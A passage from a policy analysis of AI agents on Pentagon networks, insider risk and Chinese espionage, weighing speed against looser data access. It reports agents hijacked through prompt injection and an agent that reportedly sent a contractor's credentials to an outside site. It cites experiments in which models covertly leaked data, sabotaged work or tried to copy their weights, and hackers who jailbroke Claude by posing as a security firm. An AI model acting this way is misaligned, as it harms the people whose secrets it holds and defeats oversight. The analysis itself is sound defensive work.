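A high score means that the secret training made the name more likely in that sentence. The method might fail if the name appeared only once or twice in the reports, and a high score would not prove that the man is a spy. But reducing 400 suspects to ten would save an investigator a lot of work. The method is easiest when the original model is open-weight, because the thief can download it.

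Removing names before training would help, but it would also remove some of the detail that made the secret reports worth training on. Even without names, a ship's route or a source's job may identify the ship or the source.

### When open models are only months behind

Dotterrer makes a good argument that model theft matters less than it seems. He writes that open-weight models trail the best ones by about three months, and that frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within a year. Research ideas spread through papers and public releases, so he expects the advantage to go to whoever fields them fastest. By these figures, stealing a general model would save China about three months, minus the time needed to move the file and get it running. The Pentagon would also lose little secrecy if the stolen model was one that anyone can rent.

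However, the three-month gap may depend partly on copying. Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress relies "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, better protection would widen the gap, but it is hard to say by how much because MiniMax allegedly collected more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, and both laboratories also do their own research.

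A state that stole a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos could do considerable damage with it, even if an open-weight equivalent appeared three months later. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

Dotterrer's argument is much weaker for models trained on operational data. An open-weight model released next spring will not contain American patrol reports, however capable it is, so China cannot get them by waiting. The same is true of instructions that reveal a plan, although they lose value once the plan changes.

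In his account of military talent, he writes that fitting a general model to a military problem does not spread as research does, because it depends on knowledge specific to an organisation. Much of that knowledge stays in people's heads, but some ends up in the tuned weights and the agent's instructions, which a thief can copy. China would learn almost nothing from a model tuned to fill out travel forms, but one tuned on records of ten years of submarine patrols could show where American crews expect to find Chinese boats.

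## Why does a compromised agent resemble an insider?

An attacker who hijacks an agent can collect secrets that a stolen model would not contain, such as a report filed that morning. The system that stores the report will release it because the request comes from an account with permission to read it. Security officials call harm done through authorised access "insider risk".

The US government's 2012 insider threat policy covers people who use their authorized access to harm national security "wittingly or unwittingly". That includes a clerk who sells files to China, as well as one who opens a forged email and lets a Chinese hacker into her account. A hijacked agent most resembles the second clerk.

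Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models now fit the definition of an insider risk. Their policy memorandum, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, breaks that risk into authorised access and actions that can damage national security. Models on classified networks already have the access. As evidence that models can take such actions, the memorandum cites experiments in which models covertly reported information to outsiders, sabotaged work or tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way outside such tests.

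An AI agent could act like a malicious insider if its model pursued the wrong goal on its own. This could happen even if the model were perfectly aligned, because an outsider who takes over the agent, for instance through prompt injection, gets the agent's access and supplies the goal.

If an attacker takes over the depot agent while it runs under the supply officer's login, the agent has a valid credential, so the logs show only the officer's account opening files she is allowed to open. The login may also work in the stock system, the maintenance database and the mailbox, which an outside hacker might have to break into one at a time. At one file a second, the agent would read all 200,000 files in about 56 hours, and 50 sub-agents could read them in just over an hour.

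### The Accenture case

An agent may do the kind of damage an insider could even when nobody has hijacked it. *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarises one such case, which WIRED reported on 29 October 2026. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information and runs on NIPRNet.

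The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. One source said this login gave the agent an administrator's powers and let it bypass the usual sign-in checks. The agent also needed internet access for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the contractor's login, other passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that NIST, the US standards agency, had flagged it as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

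The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it and patched the vulnerability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026). Contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it, but the sources said Accenture did not at first report this one to the government.

Accenture rejects the allegations. A spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated and, as Bot Mutiny notes, did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had happened. The Pentagon told WIRED that it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

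WIRED did not report that an adversary had used the passwords or that anyone had breached a classified network. The case also shows little about the Pentagon's speed directives, because the department had barred its own staff from using Claude and the sources describe one contractor's shortcut. But many contractors may face the pressure behind that shortcut. Matt Triner, the founder of an IT consulting company, told WIRED that contractors have to deliver faster and more cheaply but may lose contracts if they admit to an incident, according to 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case.

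Programmers test some tools on NIPRNet before installing them on classified networks, so experts also worried that an attacker with leaked passwords could try to plant a backdoor in code that later moves to those networks. According to 凤凰网, former NSA hacker Jake Williams told WIRED that the government's code scanners look for vulnerabilities and may not recognise a deliberate backdoor as one. This is a plausible route into SIPRNet, but there is no evidence that anyone used it.

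### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

People with broad access have caused much larger leaks than any publicly attributed to a military AI agent. In three famous cases, the leaker could access most of the material with their own account.

| Leaker | Access | Amount taken | Time before discovery | What officials tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Secret databases, including embassy cables from around the world | More than 700,000 documents | Nearly five months in 2010 | Copying to discs and drives, access to the cables, and monitoring of users |
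| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor and systems administrator | Large parts of the NSA's internal network | 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's disputed estimate | About ten months in 2012–13 | Two-person checks on administrators, and plans to cut their number by 90 per cent |
| Jack Teixeira, IT specialist in the Air National Guard | Top secret intelligence on JWICS | Probably hundreds of documents | More than a year, until April 2023 | Control of top secret documents, checks on need to know, and detection of phones in secure rooms |

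Manning could read cables about countries far from Iraq partly because agencies had opened their databases to one another after 2001. Teixeira's job was to keep computers running, but his unit encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the mission. In both cases, there was a decent reason for sharing the information, but the leaker had no need to know most of it.

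No monitoring system caught Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. Manning confided in a hacker, who told the authorities. Snowden flew to Hong Kong and later identified himself to the press. Teixeira posted documents to a chat group on Discord, and they spread until journalists noticed. The Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira's supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop, but had not reported everything they knew to security officials.

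The reforms mostly addressed the previous leaker's method. After Manning copied files to discs, the Pentagon restricted removable media, but Snowden, an administrator, could still copy files. A block on USB drives would not have stopped Teixeira, who at first typed up what he had read and later took printed documents home and photographed them.

Leakers automated some of this work before AI agents existed. Snowden reportedly used web-crawling software to gather files. A crawler copies whatever matches its settings, while an agent could read a million documents and pick out the 50 that matter most to a Chinese naval planner.

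### Where the comparison fails

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That comparison is roughly right about the harm but wrong about how to prevent it, because agents and people differ in ways that matter to a security officer.

A human insider has a career and a family to lose, and can go to prison. Manning was sentenced to 35 years and served about seven, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15. Such sentences probably deter many people, but they can't deter an agent, and the foreign officer steering it may be out of prosecutors' reach. Vetting is also hard to apply to agents, because investigators look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts that build up over years, and an agent can become an insider threat as soon as it reads a hostile email.

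An agency can also copy an agent, which it can't do with a trusted analyst. Copies share the same weaknesses, but they help the defender. A red team can try 10,000 hostile delivery notes on a copy of the depot agent before deployment, and investigators can later rerun a suspicious task to see whether the agent repeats the action. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such testing in the specific setting where an agency plans to use the model, followed by continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions.

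The host program can record every document an agent receives and every tool call it makes. No security office has such a record of a person, who can memorise a page and repeat it to someone later. But the agency gets the full log only if it controls the host program. If the Accenture account is accurate, the agent ran through a personal account, and the Pentagon's records may have shown little more than the contractor's login being used.

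Staff can switch off an agent in seconds, without a hearing or a trial. That stops the agent from doing further harm, but any password it has already sent out will keep working until somebody changes it.

Most existing insider programmes were designed for people, and many of their rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues reasonably call this a gap in coverage. Extending the definitions to AI agents would make some office responsible for monitoring them, but that office would need different methods from the ones it uses to monitor staff.

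### How harmless items add up to a secret

An agent can leak a secret by combining unclassified facts. Williams gave WIRED the example of a building that stores hazardous materials. The location of the materials and the building's weak points may each be unclassified, but someone who has both facts knows where to break in. Intelligence officers call this the mosaic effect. The Pentagon's own doctrine warns about aggregated data, according to FPIF's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece.

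Suppose the depot agent reads a fuel order, a list of soldiers whose leave has been cancelled and a repair schedule that ends on 3 May. None of these is secret, but a one-page summary of them could reveal when the brigade will depart. The summary would have no classification label, because the agent has just written it, so a filter that looks for labelled files would let it through.

This problem grows faster than the number of files an agent can read. There are 19,900 ways to pair 200 files, but about 20 billion ways to pair 200,000. Cutting the agent's access by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about a million. A human spy could never check every pair, but an agent can search for the few that reveal something.

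*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether agents reveal such combinations when nobody is attacking them. In one example, a user asks for a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then writes a report for the user's manager that mentions the user may be looking for a new job.

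Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks, in which no single tool result supported the sensitive conclusion but two to five results together did. Six models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6 per cent. Warnings in the prompt helped only slightly, raising a combined score for usefulness and discretion by about 3.4 points out of 100. The results suggest that models rarely hold back a conclusion just because the user didn't ask for it. However, the 88.6 per cent does not estimate how often agents disclose secrets in an office, because every task was designed to contain a secret that the agent could infer.

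An agent's web searches can also give information away. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required both private company documents and public web pages. A second model played a spy who saw only the web searches. In one example, the agent searched twice for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic during 2020. It then found the answer, 15 per cent, in a private file and used that figure in a search for the next question. The spy could work out the chain's growth by combining the three searches.

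A small model leaked some private information in 34.0 per cent of tasks. When Gurung and colleagues trained it only to answer more questions, its success rate rose from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent, but leakage rose to 51.8 per cent, partly because the model searched more. Training it for privacy as well cut leakage to 6.5 per cent with a success rate of 58.1 per cent, so most of the leakage was avoidable with little loss of performance, at least in this test. The test assumed a spy who saw every search in order, though a real spy often would not, and the team trained only small models.

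These leaks could occur when a NIPRNet agent searches the web on a planner's behalf, if a foreign service can observe the searches. An agent on SIPRNet can't search the public web, but it could still put a secret conclusion into a summary for readers who lack the clearance.

Splitting the work among several narrow agents doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes an attacker who questions several agents, each of which gives a truthful answer that seems harmless. One agent might match customer numbers to names and another might list purchases by customer number, so the attacker can combine the answers to learn what each named customer bought. To prevent this, the agents would have to know what the others had already disclosed, or a supervising system would have to keep track.

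### What detection needs

If the depot agent shares the supply officer's login, an investigator can't tell which files she opened and which the agent opened. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person it works for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes schemes that also write the limits of the agent's authority into its credential, so a service receiving a request can check the agent's identity and its limits.

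Logs have to connect each action to the person who gave the task, which is harder when agents delegate. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the task. Every credential used may be valid, but the investigator still can't identify the person who authorised the work.

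Only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, according to a 2026 industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite. That figure may be too high. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action. The organisations in the 28 per cent may mostly run agents that don't delegate, or they may be overconfident.

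*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a design that would group the logs by task. An investigator could then select the supply officer's request and list every file that the agent and its sub-agents opened because of it, including any they shared outside, without having to guess from timing which events belonged together. She still could not tell from the logs whether the officer wanted those actions or a hostile document had prompted them.

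Limits on volume can slow a theft enough for someone to notice. If the depot agent could open at most 200 files a day, it would need 1,000 days to read the officer's 200,000. The limit has to cover the whole task, because 50 sub-agents with separate limits could finish in 20 days. It also has to count both files read and data sent, since a summary of 10,000 files may be no longer than an ordinary email. But a patient attacker can have the agent search for the best 200 files first, which no daily limit would prevent.

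Limiting where an agent can send data is more effective against bulk theft. The depot agent needs to send its report only to the supply officer, so its host program can block it from sending anything elsewhere. In the Accenture case, a list of approved sites might have blocked the upload, if the risky website was not on it. Approved services can still pass data on, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak.

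None of this works on an agent that nobody has registered. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied how to find such agents on Windows computers. A coding agent connects to a remote service and runs commands, as do many installers and administrators' scripts. The study compared agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a non-AI service. Two detection rules that relied only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin.

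Their own detector also checks which service a program is contacting, what software is installed on the computer and how the user has configured it. It flagged no twins and found every test agent in most runs. But the test used one workstation and 12 artificial agents, and when an agent connected only now and then, the detector caught it in about one scan out of three. It can also miss an agent that reaches its model through an undeclared relay. An employee who wanted to hide an agent could probably do so, but the contractor that WIRED's sources describe may just have wanted to save time.

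### Why anomaly detection struggles

Security teams often look for insiders by modelling each person's normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains why this is difficult even with people. Habits change, so analysts have to keep adjusting the models. Whether an unusual action is malicious depends on the person's role and current task, and the software may lack that information. As a result, the software raises far more false alarms than analysts can review.

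The scale of the Pentagon's agent programme would make the false alarms worse. Suppose 300,000 agents each perform one task a day and attackers have hijacked ten of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of hijacked agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce nine real alarms and about 3,000 false ones. An analyst would have to check more than 300 alarms, on average, to find one hijacked agent, and the agent might finish its task before she got to it.

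An agent's normal behaviour is also harder to model than a staff member's. The supply officer might ask for a brake-pad forecast on Monday and a summary of personnel complaints on Tuesday, so an agent suddenly opening personnel files doesn't prove that it has been compromised. Its behaviour may also change with every new model, and Hegseth's 30-day target would make new models more frequent. A detector would need records of each agent's behaviour across many sessions, which current deployment software does not keep, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Even with those records, the detector could not find a backdoor that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

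Researchers have little good data for improving the detectors. *HBEE* (2026) points out that the main public dataset on insider threats is synthetic, predates tools such as Slack and contains few malicious users. A detector that does well on that dataset could still miss a hijacked agent on a military network.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, called anomaly detection the most practical way to find threats nobody has seen before. But they also said its record in cybersecurity is mixed, and that patterns human analysts write to match known attacks have historically worked better. A rule such as "no agent may send a password to an outside website" is one such pattern, and it needs no model of normal behaviour.

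Narrow access makes such rules much easier to write. If the depot agent may open only 200 supply records and requests a personnel file, the request fails and the security team gets an alarm worth investigating. If the agent has the officer's full login, the same request succeeds, and it could be part of an attack or a sensible step in the task she gave it.

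## Could looser access hand China more than speed gains the United States?

Wide access makes a hijacked agent more damaging and harder to detect, but it could still be a good bargain if the Pentagon got enough speed in return. Critics think China would gain more from it than the United States. Their argument has four premises:

1. China wants the data that American military agents can open, and it has the means to go after it.
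2. An attacker can steer an agent or take it over.
3. The more an agent can reach, the more the attacker gets from each success.
4. The intelligence China would gain is worth more than the speed the Pentagon would gain.

If all four are true, looser access weakens the United States relative to China even if every American planner works faster. There is strong public evidence that China has the means. Laboratory attacks and EchoLeak show that outsiders can steer agents, and a thief almost certainly gets more from an agent that has access to more. But the critics' conclusion depends on whether the intelligence China gains would outweigh the speed the United States gains, and they have offered almost no evidence on that.

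### Who makes the argument

In January 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, analyzed Hegseth's strategy memo in *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*. The paper briefly warns that forced data sharing gives attackers more possible ways in and "increas[es] counterintelligence risk", the risk that foreign spies will get the data. It adds that spreading AI through the force multiplies security breaches as well as capability, especially if security engineering falls behind.

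The institute gives that warning in two sentences, without a supporting case or figure. It also broadly backs the memo, which it considers a credible way to leapfrog China. It considers security a less difficult problem than enforcement, which means getting offices to share data and accept one another's approvals. It proposes "safe speed," in which the Barrier Removal Board would pair each waiver with continuous evaluation and a record of where data came from. So the institute supports only the claim that forced sharing is dangerous if security does not keep up.

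Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on physics and defence, writes in a September 2026 opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus that if speed comes with weaker information discipline, "the advantage can become somebody else’s opportunity". He cites research in which people often disclosed more to chatbots than to other people. He also recalls military enthusiasts who posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons.

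This evidence concerns what staff might type into a chatbot and has little to do with what an agent is allowed to open. Cody also concedes that the Pentagon's AI programme has not yet led to a catastrophic breach. His most original argument is that the other Five Eyes countries, which share secrets with Washington because they trust it to protect them, have reason to ask whether wider AI access adds risk. If they responded by sharing less, the United States would lose intelligence even if no one hacked an agent.

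Other supporters offer expert judgement. War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, published an article arguing that China and Russia already use espionage against AI companies and programmes, and that the United States is "woefully unprepared". *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and the military's ability to secure and govern them. They think the imbalance favours attackers, because one person can run an automated attack with little infrastructure, while a defender has to integrate, test and coordinate every new tool. Their conclusions come from three months of weekly discussions and a review of other people's work. They still want the military to adopt agents without giving up the advantages.

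### What Chinese hackers have done

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of Chinese hackers using AI agents. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

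Human operators chose the targets. Instances of Claude then scanned the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and extracted data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the operator then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

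The hackers relied mostly on free tools that professional security testers also use. Claude's exaggerated output made their work harder. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results.

The hackers used Claude as a tool in this operation, so the case is evidence of Chinese capability but does not show that China can hijack an American agent. Two details are still relevant to the Pentagon. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent, and an outsider might try the same approach on a military agent. Claude also sorted the stolen data, so the size of a stolen collection now protects it much less.

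Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 for cyber defence, uses agents to bombard a target with exploits for known, unpatched flaws. US officials believe that hackers tied to China most likely used it to breach several government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026). The CIA used its system, which was unclassified, to analyse open-source intelligence (Inquisitr, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI*, 2026). The extent of the damage is unclear. Beijing denies allegations of this kind (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

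Other Chinese groups work more patiently. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed group, has routed its attacks since late 2023 through short-lived chains of hijacked home routers and office equipment, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). It could build a new chain in less than two minutes, use it for about four hours and then clean up. The researchers who discovered the operation have notified hundreds of victims, including government bodies and defence contractors. Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were also affected. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that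 had targeted federal agencies and important industries for years.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, had access to the Army National Guard network of one US state from March to December 2024, according to a Homeland Security memo described by Defense One (2025). It took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and the data traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state. The group also uses stolen data to prepare further thefts. In early 2024 it stole configuration files from several government and infrastructure organisations, and hackers later used at least one of the files to exploit a flaw in another agency's network, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*.

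In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to government, business and infrastructure networks. It also said that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. Chinese planners preparing such attacks would want to know which depots, ports and railways the US military depends on, and logistics agents work with that information.

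The agencies were more specific a year earlier, when, according to MeriTalk, they named Volt Typhoon as a campaign to prepare attacks on infrastructure. In the cyber chapter of the 2026 assessment, they name neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon, and an article in The National Interest (2026) criticised them for hedging about specific operations under way. The agencies still say in the chapter that China is preparing for attacks, so the omission does not suggest that they now see less danger.

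None of these cases shows China exploiting a US military agent, and no other public case appears to. That should reassure the Pentagon only slightly, because it has deployed most of its agents within the past year and a hijacked one can easily go unnoticed. But the lack of a public case also means that critics are relying on researchers' attacks on commercial agents and China's record with other methods to predict something nobody has publicly documented.

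### How much extra risk is the speed worth?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose wide access makes the Pentagon faster, and the added speed gives the United States 10 units of advantage over China a year. A serious breach sets the United States back 60 units because it has to abandon plans, withdraw sources and rebuild systems. The breach also gives China 60 units, in designs to copy and weaknesses to target, so the balance shifts toward China by 120 units.

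If wide access raises the yearly chance of a serious breach by d, it pays only when

10 > 120 × d

So d has to be less than 10/120, or about 8.3 percentage points, which means one extra serious breach every twelve years. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira caused three large leaks between 2010 and 2023, or roughly one every five years. At that rate, the harm from wide access would outweigh the benefits once it made such breaches about 40 per cent more frequent, although three cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

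The sum counts the American loss and the Chinese gain separately, but they sometimes overlap. If China learns a supply convoy's route and sinks a ship, the American loss and the Chinese gain are the same ship. Counting only one of the two gives a total of 60 units and doubles the limit to 16.7 points.

The limit also depends on how long the attacker goes unnoticed. Suppose 60 of the 120 units come from files the attacker copies at the start, and the other 60 build up over a year, at 5 a month, as the attacker reads new files and the Pentagon keeps relying on plans China knows. The table shows how the limit changes when each assumption is varied on its own.

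| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Shift in the balance per breach | Wide access pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff find the breach after 12 months | 120 | 8.3 points |
| They find it after 1 month | 65 | 15.4 points |
| They find it after 3 years | 240 | 4.2 points |
| They find it after 12 months, but three quarters of the value has expired before China can use it | 30 | 33.3 points |
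| They find it after 12 months, and speed is worth 20 units a year | 120 | 16.7 points |
| They find it after 12 months, and speed is worth 2 units a year | 120 | 1.7 points |

Teixeira's leaks lasted more than 12 months, so the 12-month case is plausible. If a monitoring team cut that time to one month, the Pentagon could accept nearly twice the extra risk.

How long a secret stays useful matters even more in this example. A timetable for tanker aircraft may be useless within a week, while the sound a submarine makes can help an enemy for as long as the boat is in service. So it would make sense to give agents wider access to timetables than to submarine data. The exception is wartime, when an enemy who receives today's timetable within minutes could use it to shoot down the tankers. A hijacked agent could find the timetable and send it that quickly if it had a way to send data out.

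So far the example assumes that wide access makes breaches more frequent but no larger, whereas critics worry mostly about their size. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of taking over an agent, regardless of how much access it has. A breach shifts the balance by 12 units if the agent has narrow access and by 120 if it has wide access, so the expected yearly losses are 1.2 and 12 units. Wide access therefore adds 10.8 units of expected loss, which is more than the 10 units gained from speed. The Pentagon would break even if the yearly chance of a takeover were 10/108, or about 9.3 per cent. Since an attacker can try thousands of times a year, even a very low success rate per attempt could produce a yearly chance that high.

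Critics therefore don't have to prove that looser rules attract more attacks, but they do have to show that the larger loss exceeds the value of the speed, and nobody knows that value. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has access to operational data. If this popular view is right, the Pentagon seems to have more reason to open its data to its agents, but China also gains more by stealing that data, so both the 60 units and the 10 should rise.

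### What China could steal anyway

A breach through an agent should count against wide access only for the information China could not have got another way. Salt Typhoon stole credentials and diagrams from the National Guard's network without needing an AI agent inside it. Artex exploits flaws that its victims could have patched. If ordinary hacking would have given China 60 per cent of what it took through an agent, the breach shifts the balance by only 48 units, and the limit rises from 8.3 to 20.8 points.

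This reply is strong for unclassified data, which Chinese hackers have taken many times. It is weaker for SIPRNet and JWICS, because no public account of these campaigns describes Chinese hackers getting into either network. China would find it much harder to get the information on those networks another way, but an attacker would also struggle to get it out. The case for narrow access may be strongest on NIPRNet, where an agent can combine thousands of sensitive but unclassified records and may be connected to the internet.

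A hijacked agent that already has a valid login and knows where its user keeps things could also give hackers stealth and depth, which quick, automated hacking lacks. Joe Lin, the head of an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that hackers who use tools like Artex move very fast but are "trading off on stealth" and depth, Constantin reported. Volt Typhoon might especially value the stealth, since researchers told Kapko that the group puts considerable effort into making its operations hard to discover and trace.

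Ordinary hacking can also make an agent easier to hijack. If a Chinese group breaks into a real parts supplier's email account, it can send its hostile delivery note from an address the depot knows. It would also learn from stolen network diagrams which systems the agent is likely to use. But narrowing the agent's permissions would not stop a hacker who has stolen the supply officer's password, because he can open all her files himself.

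The extra access that over-permissioned agents could give China therefore depends on the rest of the Pentagon's security. While attackers can get in through old flaws, an official with a limited budget may do better to patch those flaws than to rewrite every agent's permissions. As the Pentagon closes the easier routes, over-permissioned agents will account for a larger share of what China can steal.

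### Does China have the same weakness?

Supporters of wide access can also reply that China is taking the same risk. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article copied on QOSHE, reports what CSET researchers found in thousands of procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published over three years. The PLA is prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed vehicles, detect cyber attacks, track ships, choose targets and advise commanders. Many of its requests set short deadlines, which allow quick and fairly cheap experiments.

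The PLA may also depend on AI advice more than American forces do. The CSET researchers say that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of weak and inexperienced officers. Some of the decision tools it has requested draw on open sources like social media and commercial satellite images. The researchers warn that a rival could flood those sources with false signals, so the United States could try to poison Chinese agents much as China could try to poison American ones.

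Procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but they give much less information about which files its agents may open. The evidence about civilian offices is better. In March 2026 Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). OpenClaw is an agent that can clear a user's inbox or book a restaurant, and it needs unusually broad access to private data. Security experts objected to the same "lethal trifecta" that Willison described.

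Under the restrictions, some employees could not install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company network, while others only needed approval first. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. China's industry ministry issued security guidelines, and its central bank published a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Yet China, like the Pentagon, was promoting agents even as it worried about them. Local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering millions of yuan in subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

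Chinese companies have also set limits. Alibaba barred its employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Both bans covered foreign agents, and the OpenClaw notices partly targeted software that employees had installed themselves. They resemble the Pentagon's order to remove Claude more than a rule about what an official agent may read. They show that Beijing will restrict an agent in civilian offices because of the data it can reach, but not that the PLA applies least privilege to its own agents.

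Even if Chinese agents are just as exposed, that is not a reason to give American agents broader access. The United States can try to exploit a poorly secured PLA agent whether its own depot agent can open 200 files or 200,000. China's weakness affects which country is likely to come out ahead overall, but it doesn't reduce what the Pentagon would lose if its own systems were breached.

A shared weakness also doesn't cancel out if one side has more to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country has a 10 per cent chance a year of a serious breach through its agents. A breach of American agents shifts the balance 120 units towards China, and a breach of Chinese agents shifts it 40 units towards the United States. On average, the United States loses 12 units a year and gains 4, a net loss of 8.

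The United States probably has more to lose from peacetime espionage. CSET researchers write that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars and weapons. American forces have far more combat experience, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Hegseth's strategy lists "combat-proven operational data" among the country's main advantages. By stealing such data, China could get what it would otherwise need years, or a war, to collect.

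In a war over Taiwan, China might have more to lose than the United States from agents that give false advice. An American officer with combat experience may notice that an agent's report of a quiet port makes no sense. If the PLA has bought its agents to make up for officers who lack that experience, its commanders are more likely to believe such a report.

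## How do advocates of speed respond?

Advocates of speed reply that critics count the harm an agent might do but ignore the harm of going without one. The advocates' arguments about isolated classified networks and China's own exposure are only partly convincing. They have better arguments about the harm caused by delay, the quality of existing security checks and the needs of the people who defend American networks. But they often assume that a reason to deploy agents sooner is also a reason to give them access to more data, which isn't always true.

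### Does faster adoption win wars?

Hegseth's case starts with the disadvantage of waiting. If reviewers take a year to approve a planning agent, nobody can hijack it in that time, but American planners work without it while their Chinese counterparts may already have something similar. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

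Some of Hegseth's critics also favour fast adoption. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) objected when his department moved the CDAO, its chief AI office, into the research branch, because they expected the move to slow adoption. Plumb once ran that office, and Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defence. They write that adoption will determine whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Their best example is a programme that helps operations centres process and act on large amounts of data. Engineers built it with the officers who would use it, had a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later.

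In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer explain how speed might help in battle. American headquarters still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, and agents that merge intelligence, update threat assessments and recommend actions can cut the time a decision takes from days to minutes. A smaller staff with agents would also be harder to knock out, which matters because China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. Jensen and Strohmeyer still want hardened networks, and officers who can check the agents' advice and take over if the network fails. The study is hardly independent, since the CDAO funded it and Strohmeyer works for the company Scale AI.

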